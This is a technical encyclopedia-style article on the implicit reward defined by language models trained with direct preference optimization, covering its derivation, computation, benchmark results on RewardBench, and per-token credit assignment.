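# Implicit reward models in language models trained with direct preference optimization

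## How a model trained on preferences comes to define a reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which one answer is labeled as better. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the scoring model, but the trained language model still defines a score for each response. This score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives the response and the probability the model gave it before DPO training, multiplied by a constant. It has the mathematical form of a reward function, and researchers call it the implicit reward.

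DPO spread quickly once people had found suitable data and the surprisingly low learning rates it needs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates the start of this spread to October 2023, when the chat model Zephyr-β appeared, and lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that followed. Open models from late 2025, such as Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, still use DPO or a close relative. In *Lecture 6*, however, Lambert judges that DPO can now produce a good model but not the best one, since most labs have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

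### Preference pairs and explicit reward models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes a response by drawing one token, appending it and repeating. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

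$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $y_t$ its $t$-th token. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41. Longer responses nearly always have lower log-probabilities, because each token adds a negative term to the sum.

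A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has labeled as better. Lambert's *Lecture 1* gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and states which wavelengths scatter more. The other mentions "the atmosphere and stuff" and calls it basically physics. The first is the chosen response, $y_w$ (for "win"), and the second is the rejected response, $y_l$ (for "lose").

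To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It posits a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ for every response and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

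When two responses have equal rewards, the annotator picks each half the time. If one response's reward is one point higher, the annotator picks it 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, a property DPO depends on, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output layer, which turns the internal state at the last token of a response into a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. Developers train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. In practice that means minimizing, over all pairs,

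$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. According to Lambert, practitioners usually train reward models for a single pass through the data because the models overfit easily.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward model is a means to an end. The standard recipe, which OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022, starts by fine-tuning a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers. Developers then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally the policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective for this last stage is

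$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it equals zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every response. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty.

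The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want. If reinforcement learning optimizes against the reward model without the penalty, the score keeps climbing while the answers get worse, for instance by getting longer and longer. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to a model known to produce sensible text.

Classic RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation. It must hold four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, the policy also has to generate new text throughout training.

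### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the observation that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper. Fix one prompt and fold the penalty into the average, so that the policy maximizes the expected value of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

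This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the quantity in the denominator, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. It falls short of being one because those reweighted probabilities do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum repairs that. The sum has the name partition function:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

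The objective now equals a true KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the KL-regularized optimum, a result well known long before DPO. It has little practical use on its own because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

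What the 2023 paper added was to run the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A policy that is optimal for some reward determines that reward up to the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels and the intractable sum $Z(x)$ no longer needs to be computed.

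What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains two language models and no reward model. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ by the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the explicit reward model's loss with a different expression, $\hat r_\theta$, in the place of the score. That expression is the implicit reward:

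$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training usually begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so the implicit reward starts at zero for every response. It becomes positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable.

As a small example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and a prompt allows only three responses, with the reference probabilities and true rewards below.

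| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reference × $e^{r}$ | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 1.23 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2.154$, whose logarithm is 0.77. Each implicit reward is the true reward minus 0.77, so the differences between responses exactly match the differences in true reward. Another prompt would have its own $Z$ and its own shift, so a response with an implicit reward of 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with an implicit reward of 1 on another.

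### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss, which fixes the direction of each update, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong the implicit reward currently is about the pair. At the start of training, both rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight rises to 0.88 if the rejected response leads by two points and falls to 0.12 if the chosen response leads by two points. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov, Sharma and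 colleagues found the weight necessary in practice because a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

The loss depends only on the reward margin, which is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss can therefore improve even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Lambert describes this as a common pattern in DPO runs. A chosen response can end with a negative implicit reward and still count as correctly ranked.

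### What the 2023 paper proved

*Direct Preference Optimization* defines two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ as equivalent when $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$ for some function $f$ of the prompt alone. Two short lemmas show that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model and have the same KL-regularized optimum, so for RLHF it does not matter which reward in a class one finds.

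By the main theorem, every such class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for some policy $\pi$, and a further proposition shows that there is exactly one. The proof constructs this reward by subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class, and $\pi$ is the optimal policy for the original reward. The last column of the table above is an example. These results require only that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

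This theorem shows that a reward written as a log-ratio of two policies can represent any pattern of preferences that an explicit reward function could express under Bradley-Terry, but not that training a particular network on a particular dataset will arrive at the right reward of this form. Concluding that DPO reaches the same result as RLHF requires several more assumptions.

DPO assumes that annotators' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit those preferences, so the "true reward" that DPO is supposed to recover does not exist. Explicit reward models usually make the same assumption, so this is not a reason to prefer either method.

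The derivation also assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a policy class tabular, as if the model stored a separate entry for each prompt and response. They show that DPO is guaranteed to find the RLHF policy if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true reward, but not otherwise.

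A further assumption is that the loss is optimized exactly on sufficient data. The loss covers only responses that appear in some pair, so the rewards of all other responses depend on how the network generalizes. The labels also affect whether the loss has a finite optimum. If 73 of 100 annotators choose C over B, the loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of about one point. If all 100 choose C, or if the dataset holds a single judgement of the pair, as is common, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore restricts its analysis to preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. In real runs, something else limits the margin, such as the number of training steps, so the size of an implicit reward partly reflects the length of training. An explicit reward model with enough capacity would have the same problem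 with the same labels.

### Preference, behaviour and goal

Saying that a language model "is" a reward model can mean that its implicit reward agrees with people's preferences, that this reward predicts what the model will write, or that the model is trying to obtain it. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

Reward accuracy measures how well the implicit reward agrees with human preference labels. It is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. The theorem does not guarantee any level of accuracy on prompts unlike those in training. Even high accuracy only shows agreement with the labels, so if annotators favour long answers, an implicit reward that fits their labels perfectly will favour long answers too.

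For behaviour, the definition of the implicit reward can be rearranged into

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}$$

The implicit reward describes how training changed the probability of a response. The policy's output also depends on the reference model. In the table, response C has the highest reward, but the optimal policy produces B most often. The reference model gives B three times the probability of C, and C's one-point reward advantage is slightly too small to offset this at $\beta = 1$. With the same true rewards and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy would produce C 66% of the time.

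Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, base an objection to DPO on this gap. They use the same relation for pairs, in which the policy's log-ratio between two responses equals the reference model's log-ratio plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. If the reference model gives the rejected response a high enough relative probability, the sum stays negative and the policy still gives that response the higher probability. This point is correct and important. Their theorem goes further, stating that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens in the data.

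That seems too strong. Substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry formula is plain algebra, and it is valid whichever response that policy makes more likely. If the data cover all three pairs in the table, the labels follow Bradley-Terry (so that 73% favour C over B) and the policy is unrestricted, DPO recovers every reward gap. It therefore arrives at the same policy as RLHF, which still puts B (probability 0.379) ahead of C (0.343). Yang and colleagues' finding is better read as a property of the KL-regularized optimum itself, which can fully satisfy the objective and still rank a pair of responses in the opposite order to the annotators' preference.

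The algebra cannot show whether the implicit reward is the policy's goal. If two language models give every response some probability and one is chosen as the reference model, the other is exactly the KL-regularized optimum for a reward equal to $\beta$ times the log-ratio, with $Z(x) = 1$. This is true however the models were produced, so it holds for a model fine-tuned to imitate cookery books as well as for one trained with DPO. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result at the token level. It shows that any language model's outputs are optimal estimates of future reward for some reward function, though that function may be badly behaved. Being optimal for some reward therefore does not distinguish one language model from another. The implicit reward also changes when an analyst picks a different reference model, while the policy and anything it might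 be pursuing stay the same. Evidence about the policy's goals has to come from how the model acts when its situation changes or from what its internal computations represent.

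## Computing the implicit reward of a response

Scoring a response with the implicit reward requires no training or text generation. Each of the two models processes the existing response once and outputs the probability it assigns to each token. The remaining arithmetic is a subtraction and a multiplication, so mistakes tend to come earlier, in choosing the models and preparing the text.

### The procedure

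1. Obtain the trained policy and the exact checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) that served as the reference model in DPO training, which is rarely the raw pretrained model.
2. Put the prompt in the same format for both models. Chat models expect a template, with markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. If only the policy gets the template, the score mixes the effect of DPO with the effect of the missing markers.
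3. Run each model over the prompt and response together, and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens only. The marker that ends the response belongs in the sum if training counted it.
4. Subtract the reference model's total from the policy's total and multiply by the beta used in training.
5. Compare the result only with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

Counting the prompt's tokens by mistake adds the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt, so the margins stay correct even though the individual rewards are off. A wrong beta changes the size of the margins but not the order of the responses, because beta is a positive number that multiplies every reward. One can therefore still measure reward accuracy, though not the size of the margins, for released models whose developers never published their beta.

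The policy and the reference model may not fit in memory together if they are large, but Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that one can run them one after the other. Training software often computes the implicit reward anyway. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the TRL training library logs the average reward of the chosen responses and of the rejected ones. Each reward is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's, with the difference multiplied by beta.

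### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the two models give a preference pair these log-probabilities:

| Response | Policy | Reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rejected | −36 | −30 | −6 | −0.6 |

The reward margin is −0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the implied probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 0.60. With a beta of 0.5, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 2 and a probability of 0.88.

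Both rewards are negative because training made both responses less probable, as often happens with DPO. The policy still gives the rejected response about 400 times the probability of the chosen one ($e^6$), compared with about 22,000 times for the reference model ($e^{10}$). Because this ratio fell, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, even though the policy's probabilities do not.

The example also shows why formatting matters. The margin comes from a difference of 4 between totals that range from 30 to 42. An error of more than 4 in any of the four totals could reverse the ranking, and a missing template could plausibly cause an error that large.

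### Why rewards for different prompts are not comparable

The effect of the prompt-dependent term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is easiest to see from the fact that the policy's probabilities must add up to 1 for every prompt, which gives

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta} = 1$$

Training can therefore raise the reward of some responses to a prompt only by lowering the reward of others, so the implicit reward measures a response relative to other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the reference model gives only excellent answers to one question and only poor answers to another. If training doesn't favor any answer over the others for either question, every answer to both has an implicit reward of zero.

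One can use the implicit reward to pick the best of ten answers to a question, but not to filter a mixed dataset with a single threshold, because it omits a term of the reward that depends on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so one can compare these margins across prompts.

### How RewardBench scored DPO models

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues ran the first large test of implicit rewards with RewardBench, their benchmark for reward models of all kinds. It measures accuracy on preference pairs, so random guessing scores 50%. For DPO models, they only had to compare the log-ratios of the two responses in each pair.

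The benchmark has five sections. Chat contains fairly easy comparisons, many of them between a strong and a weak model's answers. In Chat Hard, the rejected response often reads well but answers a slightly different question. Safety tests for refusals of dangerous requests and for willingness to answer harmless ones that sound alarming ("how do I kill a process?" would be an example). Reasoning pairs correct code and mathematics with faulty versions. Prior Sets takes its items from four older preference datasets, and counts half as much as the other sections in the overall score. Four of the DPO models show how uneven the results were:

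| DPO model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 | 76.1 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 | 69.8 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 95.8 | 49.6 | 52.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 66.4 |

Most DPO models did very well on Chat. The Qwen models were an odd exception, with Chat scores of 54% to 62% but some of the better scores on Chat Hard and Reasoning.

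Safety scores varied widely, and the average may not show opposite faults. Zephyr 7B Gemma preferred the refusal for only 25% of dangerous requests but preferred a proper answer for 92% of harmless ones. Qwen1.5 14B Chat had the reverse problem, with 93% on dangerous requests and 42% on harmless ones. The training data explain at least part of the variation. Zephyr 7B alpha and Zephyr 7B beta differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset, and Lambert and colleagues attribute beta's lower Safety score (61%, against 74% for alpha) to the removal of refusals from its data.

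DPO models' clearest weakness was on Prior Sets, where they scored around 50%, about the same as guessing. Many explicit reward models scored 71% to 75%. Some of these had an unfair advantage because they had trained on the same older datasets, but the Starling reward models had not, and the larger one still scored 71%. Giving Prior Sets half weight therefore raises DPO models in the overall ranking. Lambert and colleagues chose this weight because the older data are noisy and do not test a clearly defined task.

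The overall score of Tulu 2 DPO rose with model size, from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 73.4 at 13 billion and 76.1 at 70 billion. In the Qwen family, however, the model with 72 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 7 billion.

### When the reference model is unknown or missing

Developers often release a DPO model without saying which reference model they used. Lambert and colleagues name Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and the Qwen chat models as examples, whose documentation mentions DPO and little more. An evaluator then has to guess the reference model. When Lambert and colleagues tried a similar reference built on a different base model, accuracy fell to roughly chance. Two models with separate pretraining differ in many ways unrelated to preferences, and all of these differences affect the log-ratio.

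The alternative is to score each response by $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ alone, without a reference model. This halves the computation and works for any model that reports its token probabilities. But the score measures how probable the response is, including how probable it already was before DPO, so it is not the implicit reward. In the worked example, it would pick the rejected response. Its accuracy on preference pairs is the ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability.

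Lambert and colleagues measured the cost on 14 DPO models (the caption of their table says ten). All 14 did worse without the reference model. The average over four sections, without Prior Sets, fell by 4.5 to 18 points, with a median drop of about 12. Some of the results were:

| DPO model | With reference | Without reference | Change in Safety | Change in Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
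| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

The losses were concentrated in Safety and Chat Hard, where every model got worse. In Reasoning, 11 of the 14 models improved without the reference model, probably because the two responses in many of the coding items differ by only one or two tokens. This leaves less for the reference model to correct, and a model that can program will assign the buggy version a lower probability anyway.

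The Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points on Chat when Lambert and colleagues left out the reference model. Nobody outside Qwen knew the right reference model, so the evaluators may have used a wrong one, which would also explain the low Chat scores in the main results. This explanation is a guess, but it is a reason to distrust an implicit reward whose reference model is undocumented, even if its overall score looks respectable.

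The general finding also held on another benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), where one model's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 54.4% without its reference model.

### Dividing by length

A reference-free score has a built-in bias towards short responses. Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens removes this bias and gives the average per token.

For some models, such as those trained with SimPO, the average log-probability of a response is the correct score because it matches how they were trained. SimPO is a 2024 variant of DPO that has no reference model. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how SimPO trains directly on the difference between the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

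Averaging over tokens is harder to justify when a DPO model's reference model is available. Subtracting the reference's log-probability already removes much of the penalty on long responses, because both models' totals fall as the text gets longer. Each token may still add to the gap between the models, and averaging would reduce this remaining effect of length. However, DPO fits the sum to the preference labels, so a per-token average loses the link to preference probabilities that gave the 0.60 in the worked example. Averaging can also change the ranking. If the chosen response in that example had 20 tokens and the rejected one 80, their log-ratios per token would be −0.1 and −0.075, and the rejected response would rank higher.

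### Using a different pair of models

Nothing in the formula forces the two models to be a DPO model and its own reference. Xu and colleagues generalize the score to

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{strong}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{weak}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the strong model is any model that suits human preferences better than the weak one. They call the method Dr. SoW, for "density ratio of strong over weak", and propose it as a cheap way to label preference data.

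In tests on 221 pairs of models, 121 from the Mistral 7B family and 100 from the Llama 8B family, the ratio tended to be more accurate on RewardBench when the two models had a wider gap in their scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of answers to difficult user requests. When the two models scored almost the same on ArenaHard, the ratio's accuracy was close to 50%. Strong models trained with several other preference methods instead of DPO also worked. One exception to the trend was Meta's official Llama instruct model, which did well on ArenaHard without giving a correspondingly good reward.

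Xu and colleagues conclude that the standard DPO implicit reward is often not the best choice. Their main evidence comes from iterative DPO, in which each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference. In theory, the reward should use the ratio of each model's probability for a response to its immediate predecessor's, but dividing by the original base model's probability gave consistently higher RewardBench scores.

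This result conflicts less with the theory than it seems to. The log-ratios of successive rounds add up:

$$\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}$$

If $\pi_0$ is the model before the first round, the log-ratio of the final model to $\pi_0$ is the sum of the implicit rewards of all the rounds (up to the factor beta). When each round fits the same underlying preferences, every term is a noisy estimate of the same reward, so their sum should be more accurate than the last term alone. Using the base model as the reference instead also adds the effect of fine-tuning on demonstrations.

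With a single round of DPO, the standard denominator, the fine-tuned model that DPO started from, did better overall in Xu and colleagues' own results. Dividing the probabilities of Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B DPO by those of its fine-tuned starting model gave a RewardBench score of 77.2 over four sections, while dividing by those of the Mistral base model gave about 72. The difference was mostly in Safety, where the fine-tuned denominator scored 82.4 and the base model 62.8. The base model did better on Chat Hard, at 65.6 against 60.5. A wide gap between the models is therefore useful, but it does not fully offset what an unrelated stage of training adds to the ratio.

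The ratio of the fine-tuned model to the base model scored 67, well above chance, although neither model had received any preference training. But it was of little use for labeling training data. Xu and colleagues labeled data with each ratio and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, labels from this ratio raised the length-adjusted win rate only from 22.9% to 23.3%. Labels from the DPO model and its own reference raised it to 39.9%, and labels from ArmoRM, a strong explicit reward model, raised it to 55.2%.

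Xu and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt before computing the ratio, such as guidelines on when to refuse. Safety instructions raised the DPO pair's Safety score from 82.4 to 91.0, and instructions for code and mathematics raised its Reasoning score from 73.8 to 89.7. The overall score was 82.6 when another language model chose the instructions for each prompt. When they asked the same DPO model directly which response was better, it did no better than guessing, so the ratio contains information that prompting did not draw out.

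When the score compares two arbitrary models, it loses its original meaning. The ratio reflects every difference between them, from style to general ability, and was never trained to fit preference labels. Xu and colleagues advise staying within one model family for this reason. A score that works well for labelling may therefore be a poor description of what DPO taught a model, and any goals inferred from it also depend on the choice of reference.

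### DPO models in later benchmarks

Benchmark builders have since paid less attention to implicit rewards. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test in which models must find the one correct response among four, so guessing yields 25%. Its published results cover explicit reward models and language models prompted to act as judges, but no implicit rewards. Malik and colleagues did use a DPO model, but as a starting point for training explicit reward models and as a baseline for policy quality. The format would suit implicit rewards, since all the responses in an item share a prompt. The Allen Institute for AI's software still scores a DPO model on the original RewardBench if the user supplies a reference model.

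*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, but only two were trained with DPO. It checked whether a model's confidence in the right response drops after harmless changes to the text. On chat items, Tulu 2 DPO 13B showed no significant drop under any of ten kinds of change, while SOLAR 10.7B Instruct became much less confident when the responses were longer or had more formatting. Two models with such different results provide little evidence about DPO in general, and both are old enough to have been in the 2024 RewardBench results.

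## Finding which parts and features of a response the reward favours

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too, and every token has a score of its own:

$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Researchers use per-token scores to look for the words that raised or lowered a response's reward. Calculating these scores requires only the log-probabilities already used to compute the total reward, but interpreting them is harder, because DPO training fits only the total. Researchers can instead change one property of a response, such as its length or dialect, and measure how much its total reward changes.

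### What a token's score measures

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat writing a response as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Each token earns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which may be zero for all but the last token, and annotators compare responses by their total reward.

Let $V^*(s)$, the value of a state, be the most that any policy can expect to collect from that point on, counting reward minus the KL penalty. A finished response has value zero. Choosing the next token is now the same problem as choosing a whole response in the derivation of DPO, except that the payoff is the token's own reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The solution has the same form too:

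$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \frac{1}{Z(s_t)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\, e^{(r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log Z(s_t)$$

Taking logarithms gives the result:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

In reinforcement learning, the right-hand side is the token's advantage, meaning how much the value of choosing that token exceeds the value of the state before it. The advantage is the reward the token earns plus the change in value it causes. Over a whole response, the changes in value cancel except for the value at the start, so the sum is the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, which equals $\beta \log Z(x)$.

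### Why a high-scoring token need not be good

Suppose a prompt asks for a calculation, and every response consists of an opening token and an answer token. The opening is "First" or "Clearly", and the reference model uses each half the time. After "First" it gets the answer right 90% of the time, and after "Clearly" only 20%. A correct answer earns a reward of 2, and nothing else earns anything. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy has these token scores (rounded):

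| Opening | Answer | True reward of opening | True reward of answer | Score of opening | Score of answer | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | correct | 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| First | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −1.91 | −1.51 |
| Clearly | correct | 0 | 2 | −0.68 | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Clearly | wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.68 | −0.82 | −1.51 |

"First" has a positive score although it earns no reward, because it makes a correct answer more likely. The correct answer earns a reward of 2 in both cases, but it scores 1.18 after "Clearly" and only 0.09 after "First", because a correct answer was already likely by then. Both correct responses still have a total score of 0.49.

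Adding a change in value to a reward is an instance of potential-based shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the text so far that is zero for finished responses, and define

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the rewards $r$ and $r'$ have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the two rewards also imply the same preferences between responses to one prompt. The log-ratio is the true reward shaped with $\Phi = V^*$, but many other choices of $\Phi$ fit the same preferences equally well. For example, if $\Phi$ is 5 after "First" and 0 elsewhere, that opening gets a reward of 5, and the answer after it gets −3 if correct and −5 if wrong. The totals are 2 and 0, the same as under the original reward, so comparisons of finished responses cannot distinguish the two rewards.

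The policy and reference model determine the token scores, but not the underlying token rewards. A high score means that the policy is more likely to write this token at this point than the reference model is. The token may be good in itself, or it may lead to a good continuation.

### The altered salary

*From r to Q* includes a small test of whether token scores pick out the words that matter. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 in a job interview and was then offered 38,000. The researchers added two errors to a correct summary of the post, changing the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. They then colored every token in both versions by its score.

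The altered words stood out, and the scores of the other words barely changed. The second error stood out even though a management position fits a salary of 250,000. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO can do credit assignment, that is, work out which parts of a response made it better or worse when the labels cover only the whole response.

They call the evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. A handful of colored summaries cannot show how often the scores miss an error or highlight a harmless word. The design is sound, though, because the two versions share most of their words, so any effect of a word's usual role in a sentence on its score should appear in both.

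### How token scores change during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked token scores while training Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO for one pass over 2,000 preference pairs. They scored 200 fixed samples at 15 points during training and ranked the tokens at each point by the absolute value of their scores. Of the tokens in the top 20% early in training, 56% were still there at the end, compared with about 20% if the rankings were unrelated. Early scores therefore partly predict later ones, but using an early checkpoint to identify the most important tokens at the end of training would get nearly half of them wrong.

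The ranking became steadily more like the final one as training went on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that noisy token scores reflect an early stage of training more than a flaw in the implicit reward. They are referring to an earlier finding by Hongzhan Chen and colleagues that the implicit reward can give punctuation and line breaks too much importance. But their conclusion doesn't follow from the ranking, because any run ends up resembling its own last checkpoint, whether or not the scores there are right.

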